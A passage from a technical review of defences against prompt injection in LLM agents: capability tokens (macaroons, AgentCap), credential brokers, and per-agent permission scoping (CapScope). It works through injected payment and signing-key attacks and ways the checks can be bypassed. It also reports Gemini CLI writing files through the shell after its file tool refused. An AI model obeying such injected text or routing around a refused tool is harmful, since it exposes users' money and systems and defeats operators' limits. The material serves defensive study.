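Some models resist injection without a filter. On AgentDojo, with no other defence, Shi and colleagues measured attack success rates of 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. Mellafe Zuvic's companion study of 27 models measured how often each model attempted an unauthorised call when the injected text presented the call as necessary for the user's task. The mean rate was 0.603 for the twelve cheaper models and 0.189 for the fifteen flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview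 to 1 for GPT-4o mini.

These rates depend heavily on the wording of the attack. In a separate comparison, the small open model Gemma 3 12B never obeyed a crude injection but attempted the call in 57% of cases when the injected text made the call sound like part of the task. Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark is also limited to single-turn scenarios written by one author. A rate of zero on it is good evidence that a model resists attacks of that kind, but attackers can write other kinds. *NetInjectBench* (2026) notes that attacks adapted to a particular defence have bypassed several existing defences.

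A model's resistance to prompt injection and per-call checks can also work together. When Shi and colleagues added Progent, attack success fell to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B. The check matters more for a company running a high-volume service on a cheaper model, which may propose malicious calls far more often.

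## AgentCap: signed capability tokens for each tool call

ScopeGate and Progent allow or block each call an agent proposes. AgentCap also decides on each call, but it approves a call by issuing a short-lived signed token, which the agent must present before the tool runs. An agent can keep the token for a while or pass it to another agent, so the agent must not be able to change what the token permits. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, solve this problem with simple cryptography.

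### How a macaroon narrows a payment token

An HMAC is a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short digest. Anyone with the key can recompute the digest, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from the digest. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) chains these digests so that each one serves as the key for the next.

Suppose a payment service has a secret key K and gives a user's assistant a token that permits any payment from the user's account. The assistant wants a second agent to pay the rent, so it adds two restrictions, called caveats:

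```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 71")         # the service
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = L-17")     # the assistant
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 900")    # the assistant
```

The assistant started with the text "token 71" and the digest s0. It gives the second agent that text, the two caveats and s2, but not s0 or s1. When the second agent requests a payment, the service repeats the three steps starting from K and compares the result with s2. If they match, it checks the payment against both caveats.

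If the second agent deletes the limit on the amount, the service computes only s0 and s1, so it expects the token to end in s1. The agent has only s2 and can't get s1 from it without reversing the HMAC. If the agent deletes the payee instead, it needs HMAC(s0, "amount <= 900"), which it can't compute without s0. The agent can add a third caveat, "amount <= 9000", but the service enforces every caveat, so the limit of 900 still applies.

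The assistant can narrow the token without contacting the service or running a forwarder like the one Alice used for her debug file. A macaroon has no built-in way to be revoked, but the service can issue tokens that expire quickly or keep a list of cancelled ones. The assistant also still has s0, so an injection that reaches the assistant can use the original token to pay anyone.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the assistant could require the user's banking app to confirm the payment. The assistant chooses a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the app and one for the payment service. If the user confirms, the app creates a second macaroon with that key, perhaps valid for a few seconds. The agent ties this macaroon to the original before sending both, so a dishonest service can't reuse the confirmation elsewhere.

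Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can create a token with no caveats at all. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, therefore calls every verifier a potential forger. This is a problem if several companies have to check the same token, but not if the payment service checks only its own. Public-key signatures avoid the problem, because the key that verifies a signature can't create one. On Birgisson and colleagues' test server, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds and an HMAC took 2.8. An agent's user wouldn't notice either delay, because a language model takes much longer to respond.

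*AIP* also claims that caveats cannot express time limits or restrictions on a tool's arguments. This seems to conflict with the original design, whose examples include both. A limit on total spending is harder to express, because the service has to keep a running count that the token can't contain.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to divide work among agents. In its example, a user asks for the salary of a project's lead. An orchestrating agent narrows the token to the projects service and passes it to a manager agent, which narrows it to read access and passes it to a database agent. If the database agent's model then generates a call to delete the project, the token doesn't permit it. Narrowing a token this way was about 30 times faster than an OAuth token exchange, in which an agent must request each narrower token from a central server.

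The chain guarantees that each token permits no more than the one before it, but it doesn't set what the first token should permit. AgentCap relies on a policy that a developer writes in advance for that. Veski and colleagues instead use a small model to match the user's question to the most relevant privileges before any agent starts work. The model found all the necessary privileges for about 90% of test questions.

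### What an AgentCap token contains

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. A wrapper intercepts every proposed call and requests a token from a policy engine. If the engine issues one, a gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

Their example policy covers a banking tool called `send_money`. It permits two purposes, `pay_bill` and `send_payment`, and requires the agent to have a valid token for checking the balance. Each payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. For a rent payment, the token might contain:

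| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | 71 |
| Agent | Banking assistant |
| Session | 5 |
| Action | write |
| Resource | bank_account/transfers |
| Declared intent | pay_bill |
| Agent's trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 12:00:00 |
| Expiry | 12:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | get_balance |
| Groups for the rules on forbidden combinations | financial_write |
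| Audit record | 204 |

The policy engine signs these fields with a public-key signature. The gateway verifies the signature, then checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and that its budget still covers a call. It also checks that the agent presenting the token is the one it names, and that the call matches the token's action and resource.

The token contains neither the payee nor the amount. The policy engine checks the payee before issuing the token, but the checks listed for the gateway don't include the payee. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the wrapper as trusted, so the design relies on it to send the tool the same arguments that the engine approved. A macaroon with the caveat `payee = L-17` would make the payment service itself reject any other payee.

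### A rent payment and an injected payment

The policy marks the recipient as a bound parameter, which means AgentCap checks where its value came from. The developer labels some sources as trusted, including the user's request and selected fields that the application controls. Free text that the agent retrieves is untrusted. AgentCap records the values each source supplies. It rejects a bound argument if the value appears only in untrusted text, but accepts it if the value also appears in a trusted source.

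Suppose a user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and then pay 900 to account L-17 for the rent. An attacker has sent the user a small payment whose description tells the agent to send 900 to account X-99. The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of its conditions hold:

| Condition | Rent, to L-17 | Injected payment, to X-99 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent | Holds | Holds |
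| The catalogue includes the tool | Holds | Holds |
| Bound arguments have trusted support | Holds, because the user named L-17 | Fails, because X-99 appears only in the description |
| The policy permits the declared intent | Holds, with `pay_bill` | Would hold, with `send_payment` |
| The agent's trust score is at least 0.8 | Holds | Would hold |
| The agent has the prerequisite tokens from this session | Holds, after checking the balance | Would hold |
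| The token would not complete a forbidden combination | Holds | Would hold |

Only the provenance check blocks the injected payment. The declared intent can't, because the model supplies it and injected text can make the model declare one that the policy permits. The prerequisite doesn't block the payment either once the agent has checked the balance.

The check protects only the arguments that the developer marked. This policy doesn't mark the amount, so an injection could raise the rent to 9,000 and still pass. The check can also refuse legitimate payments, such as when the user writes "pay the bill in this file" and the payee's account number appears only in the file. The developer could label that field as trusted, but then anyone who can alter the bill could choose who gets paid.

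Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. By default, the score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% of its current value after each anomaly, while each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row reduce the starting score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. AgentCap revokes the agent's write permissions after the second anomaly and sandboxes the agent after the third.

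With the default scores and the example policy, however, a single refusal lowers the agent's score below the 0.8 that `send_money` requires. If the agent attempted the injected payment first, AgentCap would also refuse the rent payment, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. An attacker who can't steal money could still stop the user from paying a bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and a legitimate request succeeded in all of them. In one, the agent started with a score of 0.6, so that request can't have had the same threshold as `send_money`.

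The seventh condition addresses attacks like the one on GitHub, which depended on a combination of permissions. A developer can forbid an agent from holding permission to read sensitive data and permission to send messages outside at the same time. But if an expired token no longer counts as held, an agent could read the data, wait 30 seconds for the read token to expire, and then send the data, which remains in its context.

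A program can also search the policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the program checked all 28 pairs and found none that combined sensitive data with external communication. It also found that no agent could get permission to use `delete_customer`, because one rule required a capability that another rule prohibited.

### Delegation between agents

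An agent with a token can sign a new one for another agent in the same session. Let *a* be the parent token's action, *r* its resource, *b* its call budget, *e* its expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations it allows. The child token, with values *a*′, *r*′ and so on, must satisfy:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

For example, a supervisor whose token allows five calls until 12:00:30 and three further delegations can give a worker a token for two calls until 12:00:20 and two further delegations. Because *d* falls with each delegation, every chain must end. The policy also sets which types of agent may delegate to which, and it can limit the sequence of steps a worker may take.

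Before accepting the worker's call, the gateway follows the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued. At each step it checks the delegating agent's signature, compares the child token's limits with the parent's and looks for a revocation. Revoking the supervisor's token therefore disables the worker's too.

The separate signatures matter because some multi-agent systems use one shared key. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design in which all agents protect messages with an HMAC under the same key. Any of them could change a payment limit from 900 to 9,000 and compute a valid digest for the altered message. A valid digest therefore shows only that some key holder produced the message, and the permission may differ from what the user granted. Macaroons also use HMACs but avoid this problem because the agents that pass them on never receive K.

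AgentCap's rule is less flexible than ordinary attenuation in one respect. Since *r*′ must equal *r*, a supervisor that may read a whole mailbox can't give a worker permission to read only one message, unless the developer has defined that message as a separate resource. The holder of a macaroon could impose that limit by adding a caveat.

The budget rule also compares each child token only with its parent. A supervisor with permission for one payment could sign tokens for two workers, each with a budget of one, and both tokens would satisfy the rule. To prevent a second payment, the gateway would also have to count the workers' calls against the supervisor's budget.

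### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacked instances in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected tool results. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with | Utility lost without attacks |
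|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

Each condition was run only once. Chance is unlikely to explain a 40-point fall in attack success over 949 instances, but the utility losses on AgentDojo are much less certain. The benchmark has only 97 tasks without attacks, so the losses of 3.1 and 7.2 points amount to three and seven tasks, and a second run could change either number noticeably.

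A bigger reason for caution is that the researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and user tasks, so they knew every task the agent would have to perform. They froze the policies before the evaluation and included no rules that matched particular injections, which prevents the crudest kind of overfitting. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's own record of which tool each task legitimately needs. A bank's developer would have to write the policy before seeing customers' requests, so that policy would probably block more legitimate calls or permit more harmful ones.

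The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were of three kinds:

- The attacker wanted a particular text response, which involves no tool call for AgentCap to check.
- The attacker changed an argument that the policy did not bind, as with the amount of the rent.
- The attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy had not labelled as untrusted.

These gaps also mean that the zeros for GPT-5.4 depend on the model as well as on AgentCap. AgentCap enforces its policy in ordinary code, whichever model proposes the call, so a call that passed for GPT-4o would also pass for GPT-5.4 in the same circumstances. GPT-5.4 evidently did not propose such calls in response to these injections, but a better injection might make it do so.

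The researchers also ran Progent, which has a language model write its rules during the task, on the same 949 instances. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks and 59.64% with them, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. The researchers attribute the difference to Progent's rules, which often permit only the argument values that the model anticipated.

They also report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap than for Progent, so Progent's rate with GPT-4o must have been above 5.09%. Shi and colleagues measured only 1.0% for Progent with the same model. GPT-4o's rate without any defence also differed between the two experiments, but by too little to explain the gap. The comparison also can't show which system would do better with equally good rules, because people who had read all the tasks wrote AgentCap's.

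### Is an AgentCap token a capability?

An AgentCap token is unforgeable and identifies a resource and an operation, but an agent needs more than the token to use it, because the gateway also checks the agent's identity. Birgisson and colleagues concluded that macaroons are "credentials, not capabilities" for a similar reason, since the service may require more than possession. But they also cite a capability system from 1989 that tied capabilities to an identity and consulted a policy before each delegation, much as AgentCap does.

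The identity check makes an AgentCap token holder-bound, whereas a bearer token works for whoever presents it. Macaroons are bearer tokens, although a caveat can restrict one to a particular network address. Holder binding helps if a token leaks into a log, because a thief could use a bearer token immediately but would have to impersonate the right agent to use an AgentCap token. It doesn't help against an ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker influences the agent that the token names.

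AgentCap departs further from the capability model in how an agent gets its tokens. In Hardy's version of the compiler, a user could supply only capabilities the user already had. An AgentCap agent can request any capability in the catalogue and name any payee, and the policy engine decides partly based on the requester's identity. The agent can therefore designate account X-99 without any right to pay it. Miller and colleagues call the property that rules this out "no designation without authority". AgentCap lacks that property and relies on its provenance check instead.

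For a single agent, this makes AgentCap much closer to per-call authorization than its name suggests. If a developer removed the tokens and had the policy engine forward each approved call directly to the tool, the same conditions would still block the injected payment. The researchers did not test this version, but they did test limits on lifetime and number of calls without the rest of the policy. In a scenario with three malicious calls, those limits let eight calls through before the budget ran out, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls.

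The token is useful when one program approves a call and another has to enforce the decision. A gateway on a different machine can verify the signature without contacting the policy engine, although it still needs current information about budgets and revocations. An agent can also delegate a token, which it couldn't do with a simple yes from the policy engine. The evidence for the token is weaker than the evidence for the policy. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session, but its designers wrote those scenarios. The AgentDojo and InjecAgent results measure almost entirely the effect of the policy.

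### Keeping the underlying credential away from the model

AgentCap assumes that every call passes through its gateway, but an agent that can read the unrestricted key could bypass it, as with the restricted GitHub tools. Many agents receive such keys in environment variables or local files. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that a manipulated model can disclose a key in a tool's arguments, a log or its answer, and can transform or paraphrase the key first. A filter that searches for the exact key would then miss it. Attackers who obtain the key can use it from their own computers, outside the harness's checks.

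CapSeal keeps keys in a broker, a separate process on the same computer. To call a web service, the agent does the following:

1. It opens a session, and the broker asks the operating system which process is at the other end.
2. It requests permission for a particular use, such as sending POST requests to one path on `api.example.com`. If the policy allows this, the broker returns a handle.
3. It submits the handle and the body of its request, along with a sequence number, a one-time value and the time, which together prevent anyone from replaying the request later.
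4. The broker checks the destination, headers, size and format, adds the key and sends the request. It removes any credentials from the response before the agent sees it.

The handle works much like a Unix file descriptor and is useless outside the session that received it, so if injected text makes the model print the handle, an attacker gains nothing from reading it. For remote commands over SSH, the broker runs the command itself from an approved template and checks that it has reached the right server. Jin and colleagues rejected the common alternative of letting the agent use a forwarded SSH connection, because it would give the agent ambient authority over whatever that connection could reach.

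The tests compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. When a prompt asked for the web service's key, both of the others revealed it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. None of the three revealed an SSH key. None used a credential outside its permitted scope either, so the tests provide no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse better than the alternatives. CapSeal completed all the harmless tasks and added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

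An attacker can still misuse a handle within its limits, for example by making the agent put private information in a correctly formatted request. CapSeal also does not protect against someone who has taken full control of the computer, since they can read the broker's memory.

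## CapScope: separate permissions for each coding agent

AgentCap narrows permissions when one agent delegates to another, but a developer must write its policy in advance. This works better for a bank with a fixed set of tools than for a programmer whose requests each involve different files and commands. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Dimitrios Bouras, Yihan Dai and Sergey Mechtaev describe CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before any agent reads the project, a language model predicts which permissions the task will need. The harness then gives each agent only some of them.

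Coding tools often divide work this way already. An orchestrator plans the job and starts sub-agents to do parts of it, but the sub-agents usually have the same permissions as the orchestrator. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project's folder if and only if its parent could. Developers can restrict a sub-agent by hand. A guide from the company Findy describes a Claude Code sub-agent that has only tools for reading and searching, so it can't change a file even if it accepts an injected instruction. A sub-agent that runs tests needs more than those tools because it has to execute commands.

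### A signing key in an ordinary source file

Suppose a developer asks a system of coding agents to fix the failing tests for a project's login code. The orchestrator starts a runner to run the tests and later a patcher to edit the source. An attacker has tampered with a test fixture, a file that prepares data for the tests, so that the tests print a fake notice from the project's build system. The notice contains a false report that the signing key has changed and instructions to restore the build by writing a new value to `src/auth/keys.py`. The project signs login tokens with this key, so an attacker who knows the new value can forge them.

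The runner reads the notice and proposes the change. Whether the change happens depends on how the harness assigns permissions:

| The runner's proposed call | Denylist | One policy for the whole task | Separate permissions for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `tests/test_auth.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run `pytest tests/test_auth.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write to `src/auth/keys.py` | Allowed, because no rule mentions it | Allowed, because the repair requires writing to `src/` | Refused, because the runner has no write permission |

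The denylist blocks familiar dangerous actions, such as reading SSH keys, deleting whole folders or downloading files with `curl`, but the attack does none of these.

A policy written for this task is tighter, but it must cover everything any of the agents needs. The patcher has to edit source files, so the shared policy lets every agent write to `src/`, including the runner. Write access can't be limited in advance to the file with the bug, because nobody knows which file that is until an agent has investigated.

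### Rules for paths and commands

CapScope represents each permission as a pair (*e*, φ). The effect type *e* is read, write or execute, and the scope predicate φ returns true or false for the arguments of a call. The harness keeps these pairs in a separate store for each agent, outside the model's context.

For a file at path *p*, the predicate is within(canon(*p*), π), where π is a permitted file or folder. The function canon resolves `..` and symbolic links, which are file names that redirect to other files. The harness then checks that the result is π or lies inside it. Without canon, `src/../.env` would appear to lie inside `src`.

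For a shell command *s*, the predicate is allowed(parse(*s*)). The parser rejects any command that inserts the output of another command. It splits compound commands into segments and breaks each segment into a program name and its arguments. Every segment must begin with a permitted sequence, such as `pytest` or `mypy src/`, or use a program for reading and navigation, such as `grep` or `ls`. If a runner may use `pytest`, the harness accepts `pytest tests/` but refuses `pytest; python deploy.py`. A check that looked only at the start of the string would accept both.

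### Mint, Derive and Invoke

Three rules determine how agents get these permissions and use them. Here *D* is the ceiling, the set of all permissions available for the task, and Σ(*i*) is the store of agent *i*:

```
Mint:    D = P(I)
Derive:  Σ(sub) = { c' in C' : c' ⪯ c for some c in D }
Invoke:  run call (t, a) for agent i only if Σ(i) contains
         some (e, φ) where e = effect(t) and φ(a) is true
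```

Mint applies a trusted policy *P* to the trusted input *I*, which consists of the user's request and the project's file names. For the login repair, it permits reading the whole project, writing anywhere in `src/`, and running `pytest` or the type checker `mypy`.

Derive applies when the orchestrator starts a sub-agent and requests a set of permissions *C*′ for it. The expression *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that *c*′ has the same effect type as *c* and that φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*) for every argument *a*. The runner can receive permission to read `tests/` and run `pytest` because both are within the ceiling. If the orchestrator also requests permission to write to the project's release scripts, the harness drops that request and installs the rest.

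Before each call, Invoke checks the store of the agent that proposed the call. The researchers built CapScope as an extension to the Pi toolkit and installed this check separately in each agent's session. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe, AgentCap's delegating agents sign the tokens they pass on, but CapScope needs no signatures because its own code writes each store directly.

Every call that runs therefore depends on a permission from Mint. Injected text can influence which calls an agent proposes and which permissions the orchestrator requests, but neither can exceed *D*.

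The orchestrator can give the patcher a write permission that the orchestrator can't use itself. The harness checks the orchestrator's own calls against a smaller store, which may permit only reading, but lets the orchestrator grant other agents any permission in the ceiling. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can therefore still try to write through a patcher.

### Why the ceiling comes before the first file

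A separate model call makes the prediction before any agent starts work. The model receives the request and the file names but not the files' contents. Ordinary code checks its answer, turns it into the ceiling and freezes that ceiling for the session.

If the model read the project first, an attacker could write in the README that every repair requires running `tools/deploy.py`. The model might include that command in its prediction, and Derive and Invoke would then enforce a ceiling the attacker had helped to choose. Progent faces this problem when it proposes wider rules during a task and relies on someone to reject the bad ones. CapScope avoids it unless the file names contain an injection. The researchers excluded such file names from their evaluation, although anyone who can contribute files can also name them.

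Without file contents, CapScope's model can miss information it needs. Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents load automatically. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), it can describe the project's architecture, setup commands and testing practices. If a project runs its tests with an unusual command that only AGENTS.md mentions, CapScope's model has to guess the command from file names. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that repository documentation often contains commands that an agent should run.

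The user can correct a bad guess by approving one more permission, which CapScope treats as a new use of Mint. But the request comes after agents have read untrusted text, so an injection may have caused it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts, though that figure doesn't measure how many they should have refused. The CapScope experiments ran with approval disabled.

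### The 300 runs

The researchers used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. The bugs included an off-by-one error in a date range and a discount applied in the wrong case. In every run, an orchestrator coordinated a runner, a patcher and a verifier, which ran the tests again after the repair. All four used the model Qwen3.5-Flash.

Each run also contained an injection in the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file (a reusable prompt stored with the project), a source code comment, or the test output. The injected text was an instruction for an agent to run one of the project's utilities or write to one of its files. Either action could be legitimate in another task, but none of the repairs needed it. A successful attack left a marker on disk that no ordinary repair would create, so the researchers counted only actions that took effect, not proposals.

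They compared four ways of assigning permissions, with three trials for each combination. This gave 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs, or 75 for each condition:

| Condition | Attack executed | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
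| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The denylist made almost no difference because the researchers had chosen actions that it didn't mention. It might have done better against cruder attacks. The task-wide policy is a fairer comparison because a model also wrote it from the request and the project's structure before any agent saw an injection. It removed some permissions that the task didn't need, but every agent shared the ones that remained.

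With CapScope, an agent still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked every attempt in 31 of those 34.

The results also varied with the location of the injection:

| Location | Attack executed, task-wide policy | Attack executed, CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| README | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AGENTS.md | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Skill file | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Source comment | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
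| Test output | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The orchestrator normally reads the README, AGENTS.md and skill files, and 25 of the 33 successful attacks under the task-wide policy came through these files. So much of CapScope's advantage probably comes from limiting what the orchestrator can do. The separation between runner and patcher, which the signing-key example illustrates, matters most for test output, where the task-wide policy let through only four attacks.

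The overall fall from 33 to 3 is much too large to be chance, but the zeros for individual locations are less certain. Even if the 15 runs for a location were independent, zero successes would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence.

### The three attacks through AGENTS.md

All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* explains that this file's text enters the prompt at the start of a session and stays there. It can therefore influence every later decision to delegate, whereas an agent reads a README only if it decides to open it.

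Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an injection can still succeed. A sub-agent may receive more permission than its subtask needs, such as write access to a folder when it only needs to change one file. Injected text can also shape the subtask so that the sub-agent receives a permission the attacker wants. CapScope makes both easier by filling in permissions that the orchestrator forgot to request, if they suit the sub-agent's role and lie within the ceiling.

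In the login example, AGENTS.md could include a rule that every repair must also install a new signing key. If the orchestrator copied this rule into the patcher's instructions, the patcher would write to `src/auth/keys.py` with a permission it had properly received, and every check would pass.

A poisoned test could reach the same result indirectly. The runner can't make the change, but it can report the request to the orchestrator, which might pass it to the patcher. This never happened in the 15 runs with poisoned test output. However, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack on three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a defence that separates an agent's plan from the untrusted data it reads. An injection in a database passed through one agent's output and changed what the notification agent did, while the other two agents' programs stayed the same.

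It may be possible to find malicious rule files before using them. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that translates a rule file into a list of requested permissions, then repeats a task in a sandbox with one permission removed at a time. If the task still passes its tests, the tool flags the file as suspicious. It would probably flag a file that demands replacing the signing key, because the login repair works without that step. It would probably also flag a file with an honest instruction that matters only for other tasks, so the number of false alarms depends largely on the choice of test tasks.

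### Failed repairs and longer runs

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs, for three reasons:

- In two runs, the initial prediction left out permission to write to the source, so the patcher couldn't make the repair.
- In two runs, the runner proposed the correct change but had no permission to make it, and the workflow never passed the change to a patcher.
- In three runs, the tests passed but the session reached its time limit of 900 seconds, which the scoring rules treat as a failure.

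Only two failures were therefore due to a ceiling that was too narrow. The other five came from how the agents divided the work and when they stopped. The difference between 68 and 72 successful repairs is also small enough to be due to chance.

CapScope runs took 316 seconds on average, more than twice as long as runs with ambient authority. Five runs reached the time limit, but without them the mean would still be about 274 seconds. The check itself probably accounts for little of the extra time. After a refusal, the model gets another turn and often tries again. Agents repeated the attacker's action in 27 of the 34 runs in which they proposed it. Runs with more delegation calls also tended to last longer.

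Every run contained an injection, so the experiment doesn't show how much CapScope would slow down ordinary work. A model that proposes fewer unnecessary actions might waste less time on refusals. Tu and Tu trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this, and the share of test runs in which it exceeded the authority its task required fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Their tasks were mostly synthetic, and they recommend keeping permission checks as well.

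### Predicting what a task needs

Two omissions in 75 runs is a low rate, but the projects were small and each had a single bug. Bouras and colleagues expect more omissions and more requests for approval in larger jobs, such as moving a project to a new version of a library. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), least privilege is difficult to apply to agents in general, because it normally starts from a particular program whose needs somebody can work out, whereas an agent decides what to do as it goes along.

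Other tests suggest that models are unreliable at this kind of prediction. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, 120 tasks in which a model reads an instruction, examines the computer's environment and lists the files an agent may read, write or execute. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions that the tasks needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be more cautious might reduce the unused or sensitive grants, but would probably make it leave out more of the permissions that the tasks need.

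*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) argues that a missing permission is a safer error than an unnecessary one, because it only prevents the agent from finishing its work, while an unnecessary permission gives an attacker more to use. In a sample of 60 records, the paper's model wrongly denied a permission in 4.4% of cases, calculated after reviewers had settled their disagreements with the model. The reviewers attributed 10 of the 20 disagreements to mistakes by the human labeller, so the result depends considerably on their decisions.

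CapScope freezes the permission ceiling for the whole session, so any error in it lasts until the session ends. A missing permission can end the repair, and any sub-agent can receive an unnecessary one if the orchestrator requests it.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) goes further and asserts that real systems cannot scope permissions to individual tasks. It considers several agents that share infrastructure, such as a queue of support tickets. Organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments change hourly. The paper therefore argues that agents should respect their assignments even when nothing enforces them.

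CapScope is a partial counterexample, because a harness can narrow permissions for each task without changing anyone's account. However, the harness can restrict only the calls that pass through it, and five small repairs provide little evidence of how well this would work for a shared ticket queue. Relying on the agent's behavior is also risky, because an injection can lead the model to treat the attacker's request as part of its assignment.

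### Why the agents' authority is still ambient

Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a host-side reference monitor, a component that checks every access, and say it is not an object-capability system. The model still names a file or command with a string, and the harness looks for a matching entry in that agent's store. CapScope reduces each agent's authority, but the authority that remains is still ambient.

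This matters most for the patcher. If it has permission to write anywhere in `src/`, an injected comment in the code could redirect it from the file with the bug to `src/auth/keys.py`. The harness would find a matching permission and allow the write, much as Tymshare's system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing file. A permission that covered only the file with the bug would prevent this, and so would an open file descriptor for that file. Here, the permission's scope matters more than whether it is a true capability.

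CapScope checks a path before the tool opens the file, so another process might replace a folder in the path with a link after the check and redirect the write. A file descriptor avoids this because it keeps referring to the file that the harness opened. CapScope also has to interpret each command exactly as the shell will, and any difference in interpretation could let an attacker bypass the check.

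### What an allowed command can still do

When the runner calls `pytest`, `pytest` imports and executes the project's own code. In the signing-key example, the attacker controls a fixture that `pytest` runs, so the fixture could write to `src/auth/keys.py` itself without persuading any model. CapScope would allow the command and would not detect the write. Its protection matters more against attackers who control only text that is never executed, such as a README.

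The runner could also overwrite the key through the shell. CapScope removes redirections, which send a command's output to a file, before it checks the command. The runner could therefore use `grep KEY notes.txt > src/auth/keys.py`, unless something outside CapScope prevented it. Li and colleagues observed models using the shell to get around a file tool's limits in a similar way. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project's folder, but the model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had refused.

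CapScope doesn't keep information confidential either. Its read limits apply to the dedicated file-reading tool, but `grep` can search files outside the permitted folders. As in the GitHub attack, a permitted read followed by a permitted write can also leak data.

Bouras and colleagues leave these problems to a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Pi's extension mechanism does not provide one, because an extension runs inside Pi's process with the same system permissions as Pi, according to Pi's *Extensions*. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a framework that restricts network access, file access and system privileges for every process in the agent's environment, including any code that a test starts. The paper reports tests of 12 coding agents under increasingly strict policies, whose effect on performance and cost varied by model.

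A single sandbox around all the agents would have the same weakness as the task-wide policy, because it would have to let the patcher change the source. But Pi already runs each of CapScope's sub-agents as a separate process, so the operating system could let the runner's process read the source but write only to a temporary folder. This would also stop a malicious fixture from changing the signing key.

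## TACIT: capabilities checked by a compiler

CapScope can stop an agent from writing to a file, but it can't stop the agent from reading one permitted file and copying its contents into another. A sandbox doesn't solve this problem either, because it would have to permit both operations. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe TACIT, which controls where data can go as well as which files an agent can open. The agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of requesting tool calls one at a time, and the Scala compiler checks each program before it runs:

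1. The model writes a program and submits it to TACIT's MCP server.
2. The compiler checks the program. If it finds an error, TACIT returns the error message to the model and runs nothing.
3. Otherwise, TACIT runs the program in a session that can keep its variables for later programs.
4. TACIT returns the output, which the harness adds to the model's context.

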